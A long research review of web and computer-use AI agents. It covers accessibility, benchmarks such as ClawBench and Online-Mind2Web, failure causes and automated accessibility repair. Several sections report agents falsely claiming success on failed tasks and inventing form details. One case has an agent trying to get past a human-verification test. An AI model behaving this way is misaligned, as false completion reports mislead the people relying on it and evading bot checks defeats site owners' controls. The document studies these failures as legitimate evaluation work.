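*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether computer-use agents could work in ways that blind and low-vision people can follow. Most agents point and click as a sighted person does, so a screen reader user may find it hard to monitor them or take over halfway through a task.

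The researchers recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows computers. The tasks fell into five groups of 12: web browsing, media, document editing, system operations and multi-step workflows. One task was to find a 10-inch frying pan on Walmart's website and add it to the cart. Another was to close a frozen browser from Task Manager. Of the 60 tasks, 34 needed at least two applications.

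The recordings total 40.4 hours and contain 158,325 events, including key presses, mouse movements and window changes. Sighted participants mostly used the mouse, while blind and low-vision participants mostly used the keyboard. Some blind and low-vision participants moved through items in sequence, and others used shortcuts to jump between them. People in both groups tried another method when their first one failed.

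The researchers then gave the same tasks to two AI models under three conditions:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 78.33% (47 tasks) | 20% (12 tasks) |
| Keyboard only | 41.67% (25 tasks) | 0% |
| View magnified to 150% | 28.33% (17 tasks) | 0% |

The keyboard condition restricted the agent's input, and the magnified condition restricted its view. The researchers didn't add or remove labels on any website, and only a fifth of the tasks were in the web-browsing group. The fall from 78% to 42% therefore measures how much worse Claude did without a mouse. Magnification caused the largest fall, even though enlarging the screen doesn't remove any element's role or name. At 150%, the screen shows only about 44% of the original area, so the agent has to move the view to find things.

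Barton argues that the conditions "aren't artificial" because agents that read the accessibility tree depend on the same structure as keyboard users. This is partly right because a control with no role or name can be a problem for both. But such an agent usually selects an element by its reference number and lets the browser click it, so it doesn't have to press Tab 40 times to get past a menu or remember which shortcut opens a dialog box. Even a perfectly accessible page can take a keyboard user many more steps than a mouse user.

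Inaccessible controls may have caused some of the keyboard failures. The clinic's date picker, for example, would stop a keyboard-only agent. To count these failures, the researchers would have had to repair the controls and run the keyboard-only agent again.

### Two versions of an online shop

*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) describes the closest academic experiment to a fair test. The experiment used two purpose-built versions of a shop with the same products, prices, stock and checkout. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) each attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for 300 runs in total. All three used Browser Use, the DOM-based program from the advertising study.

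Two people reviewed each run. They marked it as a pass if the agent met every main requirement, and as partial if it achieved the main goal but left a lesser problem. Passes rose from 74 of 150 runs (49.3%) on the ordinary version to 134 of 150 (89.3%) on the "agent-ready" one. All three models improved, and the average number of steps fell from 9.31 to 6.49.

Much of the gain came from partial results becoming complete ones. Partial results fell from 43 to three, while outright failures fell from 33 to 13. If partial results count as successes, the success rate rose from 78% to 91.3%, a gain of 13 points instead of 40. By the same measure, Grok 4 Fast's rate rose only from 92% to 96%.

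The improvement was also uneven across tasks. Each row of this table covers 30 runs per version:

| Where the agents had difficulty | Passes, ordinary version | Passes, agent-ready version | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and the shopping cart | 22 | 29 | 7 |
| Extracting product details | 7 | 30 | 23 |
| Comparing products | 5 | 28 | 23 |
| Choosing under several conditions | 18 | 23 | 5 |
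| Interpreting store policies | 22 | 24 | 2 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. The other three were, but the tests probably made the evidence look stronger than it was. Elnaffar and Rashidi set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so ten runs of one model on one task may be little more than the same attempt repeated.

The larger problem is that the agent-ready shop differed from the ordinary version in several ways at once. More of its elements had ARIA labels and explicit identifiers. It presented product data in separate files and in JSON-LD, while the ordinary version kept the data inside JavaScript. It also had extra evidence pages, dates and clearer information about what the products were for. An agent could have done better because it understood the controls, could get at the data or had more information.

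The results suggest that labels on controls were not the main cause of the improvement. Extracting and comparing product details accounted for 46 of the 60 extra passes, and these tasks depend heavily on finding complete data. The cart task, where a clearly labelled button should help most, gained only seven passes, though it had less room to improve because agents had already passed 22 of its 30 runs.

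An ablation study, which adds or removes one component at a time, would separate these explanations. Elnaffar and Rashidi recommend one as future work. The three components (labels, data formats and extra content) can be combined in eight ways. Testing each of these eight versions of the shop 150 times would take 1,200 runs, fewer than AudioEye made.

### Damaging the markup on purpose

Bai and colleagues instead started with clean sites and made them worse. They used an automated process to build ten websites, checked them by hand and wrote 149 tasks. Eight models attempted every task on the clean sites and under six kinds of interference. Scripts scored the share of intermediate checkpoints that each agent passed, so an agent could get credit for part of a task.

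The "Noise" condition altered the DOM by splitting text into fragments, adding hidden or decoy elements, changing attributes and encoding some content. The average score fell from about 54% to about 50%, and all eight models did worse, by between 2.1 and 5.9 points. The sites and tasks stayed the same, so this is good evidence that messy markup alone can reduce performance.

Distorting the visible page lowered scores more. When the researchers changed text sizes, rotated elements and moved them around, the average fell to 45.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 13.4 points in this condition but only 3.5 in the Noise condition. Changing how the controls behaved lowered the average further, to 26.2% when some buttons needed a double click and nothing on the page explained this. Graduate students who tried the tasks scored 100% in every condition.

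The small effect of Noise doesn't show that agents can manage without accessible markup, because every agent received screenshots as well as HTML and could use the picture when the code was confusing. The researchers also kept the interference moderate, and splitting text or adding decoys is different from removing a button's name. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree might have been affected much more. AudioEye's 65-point gap might likewise shrink if its agents had good screenshots and the sites' faults were mostly in the code.

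In their advertising study, Nitu and colleagues made a narrower change by putting a real HTML button over a banner. Agents then often clicked banners they had previously ignored, but clicking an ad doesn't mean an agent has completed the user's task.

### A null result for search agents

Markup can also help agents that search for information without operating a page. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) compared an ordinary search agent with one that used machine-readable descriptions of datasets, on the same 58 queries.

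The metadata descriptions made almost no difference to how relevant the results were. About 60.4% of the datasets the ordinary agent found were highly relevant, compared with 60.7% for the agent that used metadata. The metadata agent also answered fewer queries, 40 instead of 56, and found fewer highly relevant datasets in total, 68 instead of 99.

The agent that used metadata returned a higher share of pages with machine-readable data, 71.4% compared with 48.7% for the ordinary agent. But it returned only 112 datasets, while the ordinary agent returned 164, so each found about 80 with machine-readable data. Metadata seems to have helped the agent leave out pages that had only charts, prose or no data, but not find more usable ones.

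This experiment changed the agent and kept the pages the same, so it can't show what would happen if a publisher added metadata to a page that had none. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more markup improves every kind of result. For example, structured data might make a clinic's prices easier for some software to extract without making the clinic easier to find.

### Is the markup the cause?

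Comparing good and bad pages takes less work than repairing them, but it can easily mislead. *Tactile* (2026) describes a tool that helps agents operate Mac applications through accessibility data, falling back on text recognition and screenshots. Without the tool, OpenAI's Codex completed 45.22% of tasks in applications with good accessibility data and 27.78% in those with limited data.

That 17-point gap could come from the missing data, but the two groups contain different applications and different tasks. A drawing program, for example, might have poor accessibility data and also be hard to use. The effect of adding the tool is more informative because it compares each application with itself. Success rose by 10.04 points in the applications with good data and by 5.55 in the others, which is consistent with agents benefiting from accessibility data when it exists. But the percentages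 are also consistent with the second group having only about 36 tasks, in which case its gain would be two tasks.

Developers' choices about what to label create another difficulty. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined AndroidControl, a collection of recorded tasks that researchers use to train and test phone agents. Among tappable graphics with no text of their own, such as icon buttons, the ones people touched during the tasks had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens. About 3.5 points of this gap came from which element people chose within a screen, and the rest from differences between screens.

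Developers probably label the buttons that people use most, and those buttons may also be larger, more familiar or easier to find. If an agent succeeds more often with labelled buttons, the labels may be only part of the reason. The same pattern can make a benchmark too easy, because its tasks use controls that are better labelled than the rest of the screen.

Training, however, could reduce how much agents benefit from good labels. In the AndroidControl dataset, about 43% of the elements that need a description don't have one. Agents trained on these screens may have learned to guess what an element does from its position and nearby text. If so, repairing labels would help them less than it would help agents trained on well-labeled pages. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the data but didn't test agents, so this remains a guess.

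The controlled experiments make it very likely that bad markup causes some failures, but they don't support a single figure for how much accessibility repairs help, because the effect depends on what else the agent receives. A missing name on the clinic's calendar button could stop every booking by an agent that reads only the accessibility tree, yet make no difference to one that can recognise the icon in a screenshot. The comparison by Enomoto and colleagues also suggests that the effect varies, since stronger models did better with full HTML than with the tree. Site owners can expect the largest gains from repairing labels where a faulty control blocks a common task and the agent has no other way to identify that control.

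## How often do agents fail on real websites, and how much of it is the page's fault?

In tests on live websites, agents have failed at anywhere from under a third of tasks to more than nine in ten. None of the main benchmarks records how accessible its sites are, so nobody can calculate what share of these failures comes from badly built pages. Researchers' error analyses do, however, trace many failures to bot blocking, logins and the agents' own decisions.

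### Testing an agent on a live site

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose tasks for *ClawBench* by asking people which websites they regularly used and what they did there, such as ordering food or applying for jobs. They dropped tasks that only involved looking something up, and tasks that needed a phone code, an identity check or a payment with no safe place to stop. This left 153 tasks on 144 live sites.

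Most of these tasks end in an action that is hard to undo, so ClawBench's software blocks the final request, the message from the browser that would place the order or send the application. A person completes each task first and marks this request. When an agent sends the same request, the software saves its contents and blocks it. On the clinic's site, an agent could choose a day and fill in the form, but the clinic would never receive the booking.

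A fixed script is often too rigid to judge whether an agent succeeded, because pages change and a task can have several correct routes. Researchers therefore use human reviewers or a language model as judge. ClawBench uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compares the agent's run with the human run. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's own runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's.

The 85% agreement consists entirely of runs that both the judge and the reviewers failed. The judge passed ten of GPT-5.4's 153 runs and the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, which is possible only if they passed entirely different runs. GPT-5.4's total may be about right, but the judge was a poor guide to which tasks it had completed.

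Live sites also change, which can make the tasks written for them out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. A test can also vary with the tester's location, since European visitors may get a cookie banner that Americans don't.

### Copied websites

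WebArena hosts its own websites so that the pages stay the same for every agent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* uses close copies of commercial sites and checks each task automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 75% of *REAL*'s tasks.

Agents tend to score higher on copies of websites than on live ones. According to Neurohive's *ClawBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.4% on WebArena-Verified, a version of WebArena, but 33.3% on ClawBench. The tasks also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of live pages alone. But copies do leave out some obstacles. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence WebVoyager* that simulated sites often lack the embedded frames, canvas drawings and advanced date pickers that are common on live ones.

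Agents also fail on copies of websites, where nothing is set up to block them. *WebXSkill* (2026) gave agents reusable procedures, called skills, for WebArena's copied sites and examined the failed runs. In 38% of them, the skill worked but the agent made a mistake afterwards. In another 36%, the agent never used a skill. The most common mistake was completing the steps correctly and then reporting the wrong answer. Page structure had some effect. Skills ran reliably 96% of the time on the shopping site and 52% on the more complex content management system, although many of the errors there were harmless.

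### Why the early scores were too high

WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites. By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on it. Xue and colleagues tested how hard the tasks were by writing a simple agent that ran a Google search, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks without doing anything else on a website.

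Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and the simple agent solved only 22% of a sample. Human reviewers then judged six full agents. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Browser Use succeeded on 30.0%, compared with a reported 89%.

Akkil and colleagues found further reasons for the high WebVoyager scores. Developers removed different sets of tasks before testing. Browser Use's developers excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. They also rechecked runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, but not those marked as successful, so the corrections could only raise the score.

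Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on 535 revised tasks under fixed rules and measured a success rate of 68.6%. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from programs, probably explain little of the difference, because the rules let people solve them. Booking.com's calendars and filters may be harder to operate, but its tasks may also be harder. Some of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent.

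### ClawBench's 33%

The 33% that headlines quote from ClawBench belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models in the April 2026 paper:

| Model | Tasks passed | Median browser actions | Runs that hit the 30-minute limit without passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 10.5% |
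| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.2% |

Sixty-eight of the 153 tasks were not solved by any of the eight models. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after four actions, so its score is a poor measure of how well it reads pages. All the models ran in the same browser program, OpenClaw, and might do better or worse in another.

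The scoring was lenient in that an agent could pass without sending the final request if it had completed every earlier step and was blocked at an accepted end point. The models passed 215 runs in total, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, so at least 104 passes came from runs that never sent one.

TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, a newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, is stricter. On its leaderboard, a run passes only if the agent sends the right final request and a judge confirms the contents. The top entry in May 2026 sent the right kind of request in 63 tasks (48.5%) but passed only 24 (18.5%). In the other 39 of those 63 tasks, the agent got all the way through the site, but the judge didn't confirm what it submitted. It had managed to operate the controls, although an unclear form could still have led it to enter the wrong details.

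ClawBench's leaderboard attributes this result to a model called openrouter-owl-alpha, but the project's news page lists the same scores under GLM-5.1. The tasks and rules both changed, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline from 33%. Few outside teams have submitted results, according to Steel.dev's *ClawBench*. The May scores also predate GPT-6 Astra.

### The study behind TechRadar's report

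On 3 September 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* described a study by Decodo, a company that sells proxy servers and web-scraping tools. Decodo compared 45 AI agents on ten functions, including filling in forms, buying things and keeping track of several tabs. No product reached the maximum score of 20. Claude for Chrome scored 18 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Chrome Extension scored 14.

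Lagonsin (2026) explains in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* that Decodo first scored how clearly each maker documented a function, then tried selected claims in real workflows and recorded crashes, timeouts and unfinished tasks. A product could therefore lose points because its maker hadn't documented a feature, so these points aren't success rates.

Purchases had the lowest average score, 0.43 out of two points. Six of the 45 products got full marks, which made up about 12 of the roughly 19 points awarded. If Decodo gave only whole points, at least 31 products scored zero. Agents often reached the checkout but failed to complete the purchase.

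TechRadar adds in its headline that agents fail "despite claiming they can", but the products' makers made those claims. Decodo didn't measure how often an agent tells its user that a failed task has succeeded.

### When an agent wrongly reports success

In one such case from ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets on DoorDash. It filled the cart, said both items were correct and reached the checkout. But the request it triggered lacked the cart's identifier, so there was no valid order. The judge also faulted it for choosing one box of 20 McNuggets instead of two boxes of ten, even though the task asked for a 20-piece box.

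*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* measured how often agents were wrong when they signalled that a task was complete, on sites that researchers had deliberately altered. Claude Opus 4.7 had failed in 55% of the runs it ended with this signal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58%. Four other agents that read text signalled completion in nearly every run, and had failed in 54% to 85% of those runs. Agents that worked only from the screen signalled completion less often, but had failed in 65% to 94% of the runs where they did.

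In one run, the altered site sent Gemini 3.1 Pro a false confirmation that a product return had been accepted. The agent didn't check the order's status before reporting that it had finished. A person might have believed the message too, so these rates show how agents handle misleading sites, not how often agents mislead users on ordinary ones. The worst overclaiming in Bai and colleagues' test also occurred on altered sites.

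Agents also falsely report success on tasks outside websites. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps whose databases show what an agent changed. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false report of success. Rates were higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after little exploration. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the safety reports it publishes with its Claude 5 models, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

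A poorly built page can make a false report more likely. Suppose the clinic's form rejects a booking by turning a field's border red, with no error message. An agent that works from screenshots may notice the colour, but one that reads only text may have no sign that the booking failed.

### What stopped the agents

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on ClawBench. They gave some runs more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

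| Cause | Runs | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot blocking | 8 | 31% |
| Stopping before the final submission | 7 | 27% |
| Getting stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | 19% |
| Choosing the wrong version of a product | 4 | 15% |
| Looping on a page that kept changing | 3 | 12% |
| Inventing details for a form | 2 | 8% |

**Bot blocking.** Sites can identify agents by their network addresses, inconsistencies in their browsers, or unnatural typing and mouse movements. In one ClawBench run, Zillow, a property site, required an agent using GLM-5 to press and hold a button to prove it was human. The agent recognised the test, tried several ways past it, then went to another rental site, where it submitted nothing. Better labels would not have helped, because the site was working as its owner intended. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026),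 which describes a system that uses agents to test websites, concludes that a robust solution would require site owners to approve the agents' network addresses.

The share of failures due to blocking depends heavily on a benchmark's rules. Xue and colleagues removed sites with strong bot protection, so blocking hardly appears in their results. Some WebVoyager tests counted a CAPTCHA as an ordinary failure, while Akkil and colleagues let a person solve it.

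**Logins and missing pages.** *AgentHeal* (2026) groups login walls with bot rules and moved or deleted pages, because retrying the same address won't get past any of them. A site may need a login to protect its users, so a login wall isn't necessarily a defect. A login form with unlabelled fields would be a defect, but ClawBench's categories don't separate failures caused by such a form from those caused by the login requirement itself.

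**Dynamic controls and pop-ups.** On Airbnb, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 1,204 actions on a changing page before time ran out. Xue and colleagues also found that agents took more steps on failed tasks, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-ups. They don't report a separate share for pop-ups.

**Planning and carelessness.** On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the right kinds of product in its cart and opened the checkout, but the run ended while it was typing the address. Some agents on ClawBench reached the final confirmation but didn't press the button. ClawBench counts this as a failure, but an agent that stops there may be following a sensible safety rule. Decodo gave points to products whose makers documented a pause for the user's approval before a purchase.

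Operator's errors on Online-Mind2Web have a different pattern. Xue and colleagues classified 57.7% of them as filtering or sorting errors and 19.6% as navigation errors. Operator often overlooked a limit in the user's request or entered the wrong range. It also missed unusual site features that some tasks needed.

*WebFovea* (2026) also breaks down the results of an agent that works from images of live pages. Across all its versions, the agent answered about 55 of 100 tasks correctly at least once. Another 16 involved sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach, and 13 had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition. About ten failures came from obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, canvas controls, frames and dense charts, or from answers spread over several pages. Only three came from wrong decisions by the agent.

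That makes pages look more to blame than ClawBench does, partly because of how failures were counted. *WebFovea* used the best result from several runs, so careless mistakes on a task didn't count if any run succeeded, while an obstacle that stopped every version still did.

### The page's share

Error categories usually describe what an agent did, which may not explain why. If an agent books a clinic appointment for 12 January instead of 12 December, a reviewer will record a wrong date. The agent may have misread the request, or the calendar may have shown two 12s without labelling the month of either.

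One ClawBench task shows how hard it is to divide the blame between the page and the agent. Agents had to create a meeting poll with four times on the scheduling site Doodle, whose weekly calendar has a grid of time slots. GPT-5.4 reported that the slots weren't "exposing stable browser controls", tried about a dozen scripts to get around this and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash got stuck at the same grid and repeated an invalid element reference about 108 times. Qwen 3.5 switched to the month view, entered the four times and finished. A clearer grid might have let GPT-5.4 finish too, but so might switching to the month view.

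The natural definition of the page's share is the proportion of failures that a repair would remove:

page's share = (failures before repair − failures after repair) ÷ failures before repair

Failures on the worst site in AudioEye's study fell from 69% to 4%, a 94% reduction. Nobody has published the same calculation for a broad sample of live sites. None of the live benchmarks described here records missing names, images of text or other accessibility faults on its sites, and Zhang and colleagues say ClawBench underrepresents tasks that depend on accessibility features.

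*A11yLTLNav* (2026) studied tools that find accessibility faults. One tool used a web agent, which reached its step limit in 59.3% of 516 runs. The tool reported 276 faults on 31 websites, and reviewers confirmed 158 of them. These figures don't show what share of failures the pages caused, because an agent can hit a fault and still finish, or run out of steps for another reason.

The ClawBench sample gives only a rough idea of how often the page is at fault. Pages that kept changing were a cause in three of the 26 failures, and if the sample were random, the true share could be between about 2% and 30%. Unlabelled controls may also have caused some of the failures in which the agent chose the wrong product or stopped early, and some of the loops may have been the agent's fault.

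### Which failures shrink as models improve?

Xue and colleagues ran Anthropic's computer use tool with two successive models on the same 300 tasks on live websites, and people judged the results. The success rate rose from 29.0% with Claude 3.5 to 56.3% with Claude 3.7, and failures fell by 38%, from 213 to 131. The researchers didn't repair any pages, so most of this improvement probably came from the model and its tool.

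By then, Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of easy tasks, which took a person five steps or fewer, and Operator completed 83.1%, but both still had trouble with harder tasks. Operator checked its own work and added missing filters, while most of the other agents ignored requirements or stopped too soon more often than Operator did.

Later gains on the same benchmark were smaller. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use raised accuracy from 38.3% to 40.0%, a gain of five tasks. With SeeAct, GPT-5 scored 42.3% and the older o3 scored 39.0%. Either difference could be due to chance. The program around the model may matter more than the model, since Claude 3.7 had scored 56.3% with Anthropic's own tool, though the two evaluations may have judged success differently. Princeton has since paused new results on its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard,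 so it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

No published series breaks down the causes of failure in the same way across model generations. Individual cases suggest that better models make fewer planning mistakes and find more ways around awkward controls, as Qwen 3.5 did on Doodle. Failures caused by bot blocking are less likely to decline as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified a CAPTCHA on PayPal but still couldn't complete the task.

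Newer tests also use longer tasks. *Odysseys* (2026) contains 200 tasks that span several live websites, because short tasks on single sites had become too easy for the best models. The top model completed 44.5% of the *Odysseys* tasks perfectly, according to NameOcean's *Web Agents Just Met Their Match*. Long tasks require more planning and memory, but they also involve more pages, any of which may be badly built.

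Agents make many mistakes even when their tasks don't involve a live website. ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark, gives them everyday jobs, such as reconciling expenses, using prepared collections of emails, spreadsheets and other files. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 62.5% of the tasks (Faisal, 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*).

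## How common are these defects, and can they be repaired automatically?

The live benchmarks don't record missing names or alt text, but two annual surveys count these and similar defects across the web. Most home pages have at least one such defect. Software can find and fix many of them, but automatic repairs introduce new faults.

### Two surveys of the web

Each year WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, runs an automated checker called WAVE on the home pages of the top million websites. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) lists the results since 2019. In 2026, 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure, up from 94.8% in 2025. The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026).

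The change is less dramatic than some commentators suggest. The 2026 share is the same as in 2024 and still below the 97.8% of 2019, and Ott thinks a statistician would probably treat the rise as normal variation. The average page also grew from 1,257 elements in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025) to 1,437 in 2026, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*. Errors increased by 10% and elements by 14%, so about one element in 26 had an error instead of one in 24. This ratio can also mislead, because adding generic containers lowers it without removing any barriers.

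Six kinds of failure make up 96% of the errors. The shares below are from 2025, and the last column gives their probable effect on agents:

| Failure | Home pages, 2025 | Probable effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | None in extracted text; harder to read in a screenshot |
| Image with no alt text | 55.5% | An image with no name |
| Form field with no label | 48.2% | A field whose purpose the agent must guess |
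| Empty link | 45.4% | A link with an address but no name |
| Empty button | 29.6% | The same problem as the clinic's calendar button |
| No document language | 15.8% | Probably little |

A11y News' *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* gives the same order for 2026, and Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* puts low contrast at 83.9% that year. Missing alt text became slightly less common. Its 2026 figure is probably the 53.1% that a11ybot's *1.1.1 Non-text Content* quotes from WebAIM.

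A page counts as failing if even one of its images lacks alt text, so these shares overstate how often an agent will encounter a given fault. In 2025, 18.5% of images had no alt text, and 44% of those were inside links, which left the links without a description. About 34% of form fields had no proper label. Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors per home page and government sites 37.2, so shopping agents work on some of the pages with the most errors.

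The second survey, the *Accessibility* (2025) chapter of HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, covers about 17 million sites and includes some pages other than home pages. Accessible names were missing from about 25% of form inputs, and from about 9% of buttons on desktop pages and 11% on mobile pages. Between 13% and 14% of images had no `alt` attribute, and another 30% had an empty one. The data don't show how many of the images with empty attributes are only decoration. About 8.5% of alt texts ended in a file extension such as `.jpg`, usually because publishing software had inserted the file name.

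Neither survey reports how many images contain words. WebAIM also checks pages after their scripts have run, so it wouldn't count the clinic's late-loading prices as a fault, even though a plain fetch misses them.

### What a checker can detect

A rule-based checker runs fixed tests on a page open in a browser. One of the best known is axe-core, which powers the accessibility tests in Google's Lighthouse. On the clinic's page, it would flag the photo with no alt text and the button with no name. It would probably pass the date picker, because a `<div>` containing words breaks no simple rule and the fault appears only when someone tries to use the picker with a keyboard. It would normally also pass the photo if the developer gave it an empty `alt`.

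*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared axe-core with AI agents, using expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms. The comparison covered 250 combinations of a page and a WCAG criterion, and the experts had reported a violation in 78 of them. Axe-core found 36% of these violations and the agents found 86%. Each agent handled one criterion and had written instructions for judging it, along with tools for inspecting the page, taking screenshots and pressing keys.

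| Criterion | Cases the experts reported | Found by axe-core | Found by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, role and value of controls | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Structure and relationships | 17 | 8 | 14 |
| Text alternatives for images and other non-text content | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Keyboard operation | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Order of keyboard focus | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| All 15 criteria with reported cases | 78 | 28 | 67 |

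Axe-core was nearly perfect at detecting faults in the names and roles of controls, which matter most to an agent that reads the accessibility tree. A site owner can therefore find many of the worst faults for agents with a free tool. The tool did badly on image descriptions, which need a person to judge their meaning, and on keyboard faults, which are found by using the page.

The agents also raised more apparent false alarms. The experts' reports didn't include 53 of the agents' 120 findings, compared with three of axe-core's 31, so precision was 56% for the agents and 90% for axe-core. Some of the 53 may be real faults that the experts missed. Mishra and colleagues marked 27 as candidates without opening the saved pages, and accepting them all would raise the agents' precision to 78%. Agents are also expensive. One run with GPT-5.5 cost about $64 for the 250 checks, so testing one page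 against all 40 criteria in the system would cost about $10.

Agents do less well when they have to find the faulty element themselves. In *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned 121 faults confirmed by human reviewers into tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions named the element to inspect and the check to apply. At the hardest, they gave only a broad category such as "Links". Agents reported some faults at the easiest level but did worse as the instructions became vaguer. Giving them the text of the accessibility standards or more browser steps didn't consistently help, which suggests that their main difficulty was gathering the right evidence from the page.

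A tool built for one kind of fault can be more precise. Reviewers confirmed 88.7% of the 309 navigation failures that *A11yLTLNav*'s own checker reported on live websites, compared with 57.2% for the general web agent in the same study.

### Websites that coding agents build

Many people now make websites by describing what they want to a coding agent and publishing the result without reading the code, a practice called vibe coding. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents with four language models build 90 sites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. The researchers ran three automated checkers while working through each site's functions.

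None of the 90 sites was fully accessible, and the checkers flagged an average of 80.43 interface elements per site. About 63 of these were flagged for low contrast, which matters little to an agent that reads text. But 58 sites had controls with faulty names, roles or values, and 27 of the meal planners had form fields without reliable names. One course catalogue had a button that displayed "EpochHistory, in context" but had the accessible name "Go to course catalog". The same kind of mismatch sent an agent to the wrong button in Merj's test.

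Eighty of these 90 sites passed every functional test, so an owner who only clicked around would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The coding agents mentioned accessibility in about half of the runs with readable reasoning, but they didn't run an accessibility check in any of the 90 runs. More reasoning effort made no significant difference.

A high count of flagged elements doesn't always mean a site is hard to use. Three blind testers tried one site of each type. They reported ten, seven and five problems on a meal planner with 15 flagged elements, but only two, two and three on a travel journal with 25.

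The figure of 80.43 does not show that AI-written sites are worse than the average home page, which has 56.1 errors, because Huq and colleagues used more checkers, tested several states of each site and had no human-built sites for comparison. Earlier studies they review found AI-written code slightly more accessible than human-written code. According to *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026), WebAIM's 2026 report nevertheless names AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor to that year's decline. This is hard to test because, as HTTP Archive points out, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether AI helped build a site.

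*AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) argues that models learn from a web full of defects and reproduce them, and that people can now publish such pages much faster, without involving anyone who knows the rules. If so, AI could add many faulty pages to the web even if each one were no worse than average.

### How automatic repair works

A repair system usually has four steps. For the clinic's calendar button, they would be:

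1. **Detect.** A checker reports the fault and its location, such as "button has no name", with the path to the element.
2. **Generate.** A language model receives the report and the page's HTML, sometimes with a screenshot, and writes a new version containing `aria-label="Show free appointments"`.
3. **Render.** A browser opens the new version, because some faults, such as poor contrast, depend on how the styles combine.
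4. **Verify.** The checker runs again. The system keeps the change if the page has fewer faults, and otherwise discards it or asks the model to try again.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WebAccessVL*, trained models for this job. An annotator corrected 1,500 web pages by hand, spending about seven to ten minutes on each. The researchers used 500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and counted violations with IBM's accessibility checker:

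| Version of the test pages | Violations per page |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.335 |
| GPT-5, given instructions only | 1.681 |
| Gemma 3, given instructions only | 4.427 |
| Gemma 3, trained on corrected pages | 0.440 |
| The same, with the checker's report as input | 0.352 |
| The same, with repeated checking and repair | 0.211 |

A trained version of another small model, Llama 3.2 Vision, reached 0.244 with the full method. Most of the improvement came from training on corrected pages, and repeated checking removed some of the remaining faults. Sometimes it caught faults that the first repair had created, such as dark text on a newly darkened background.

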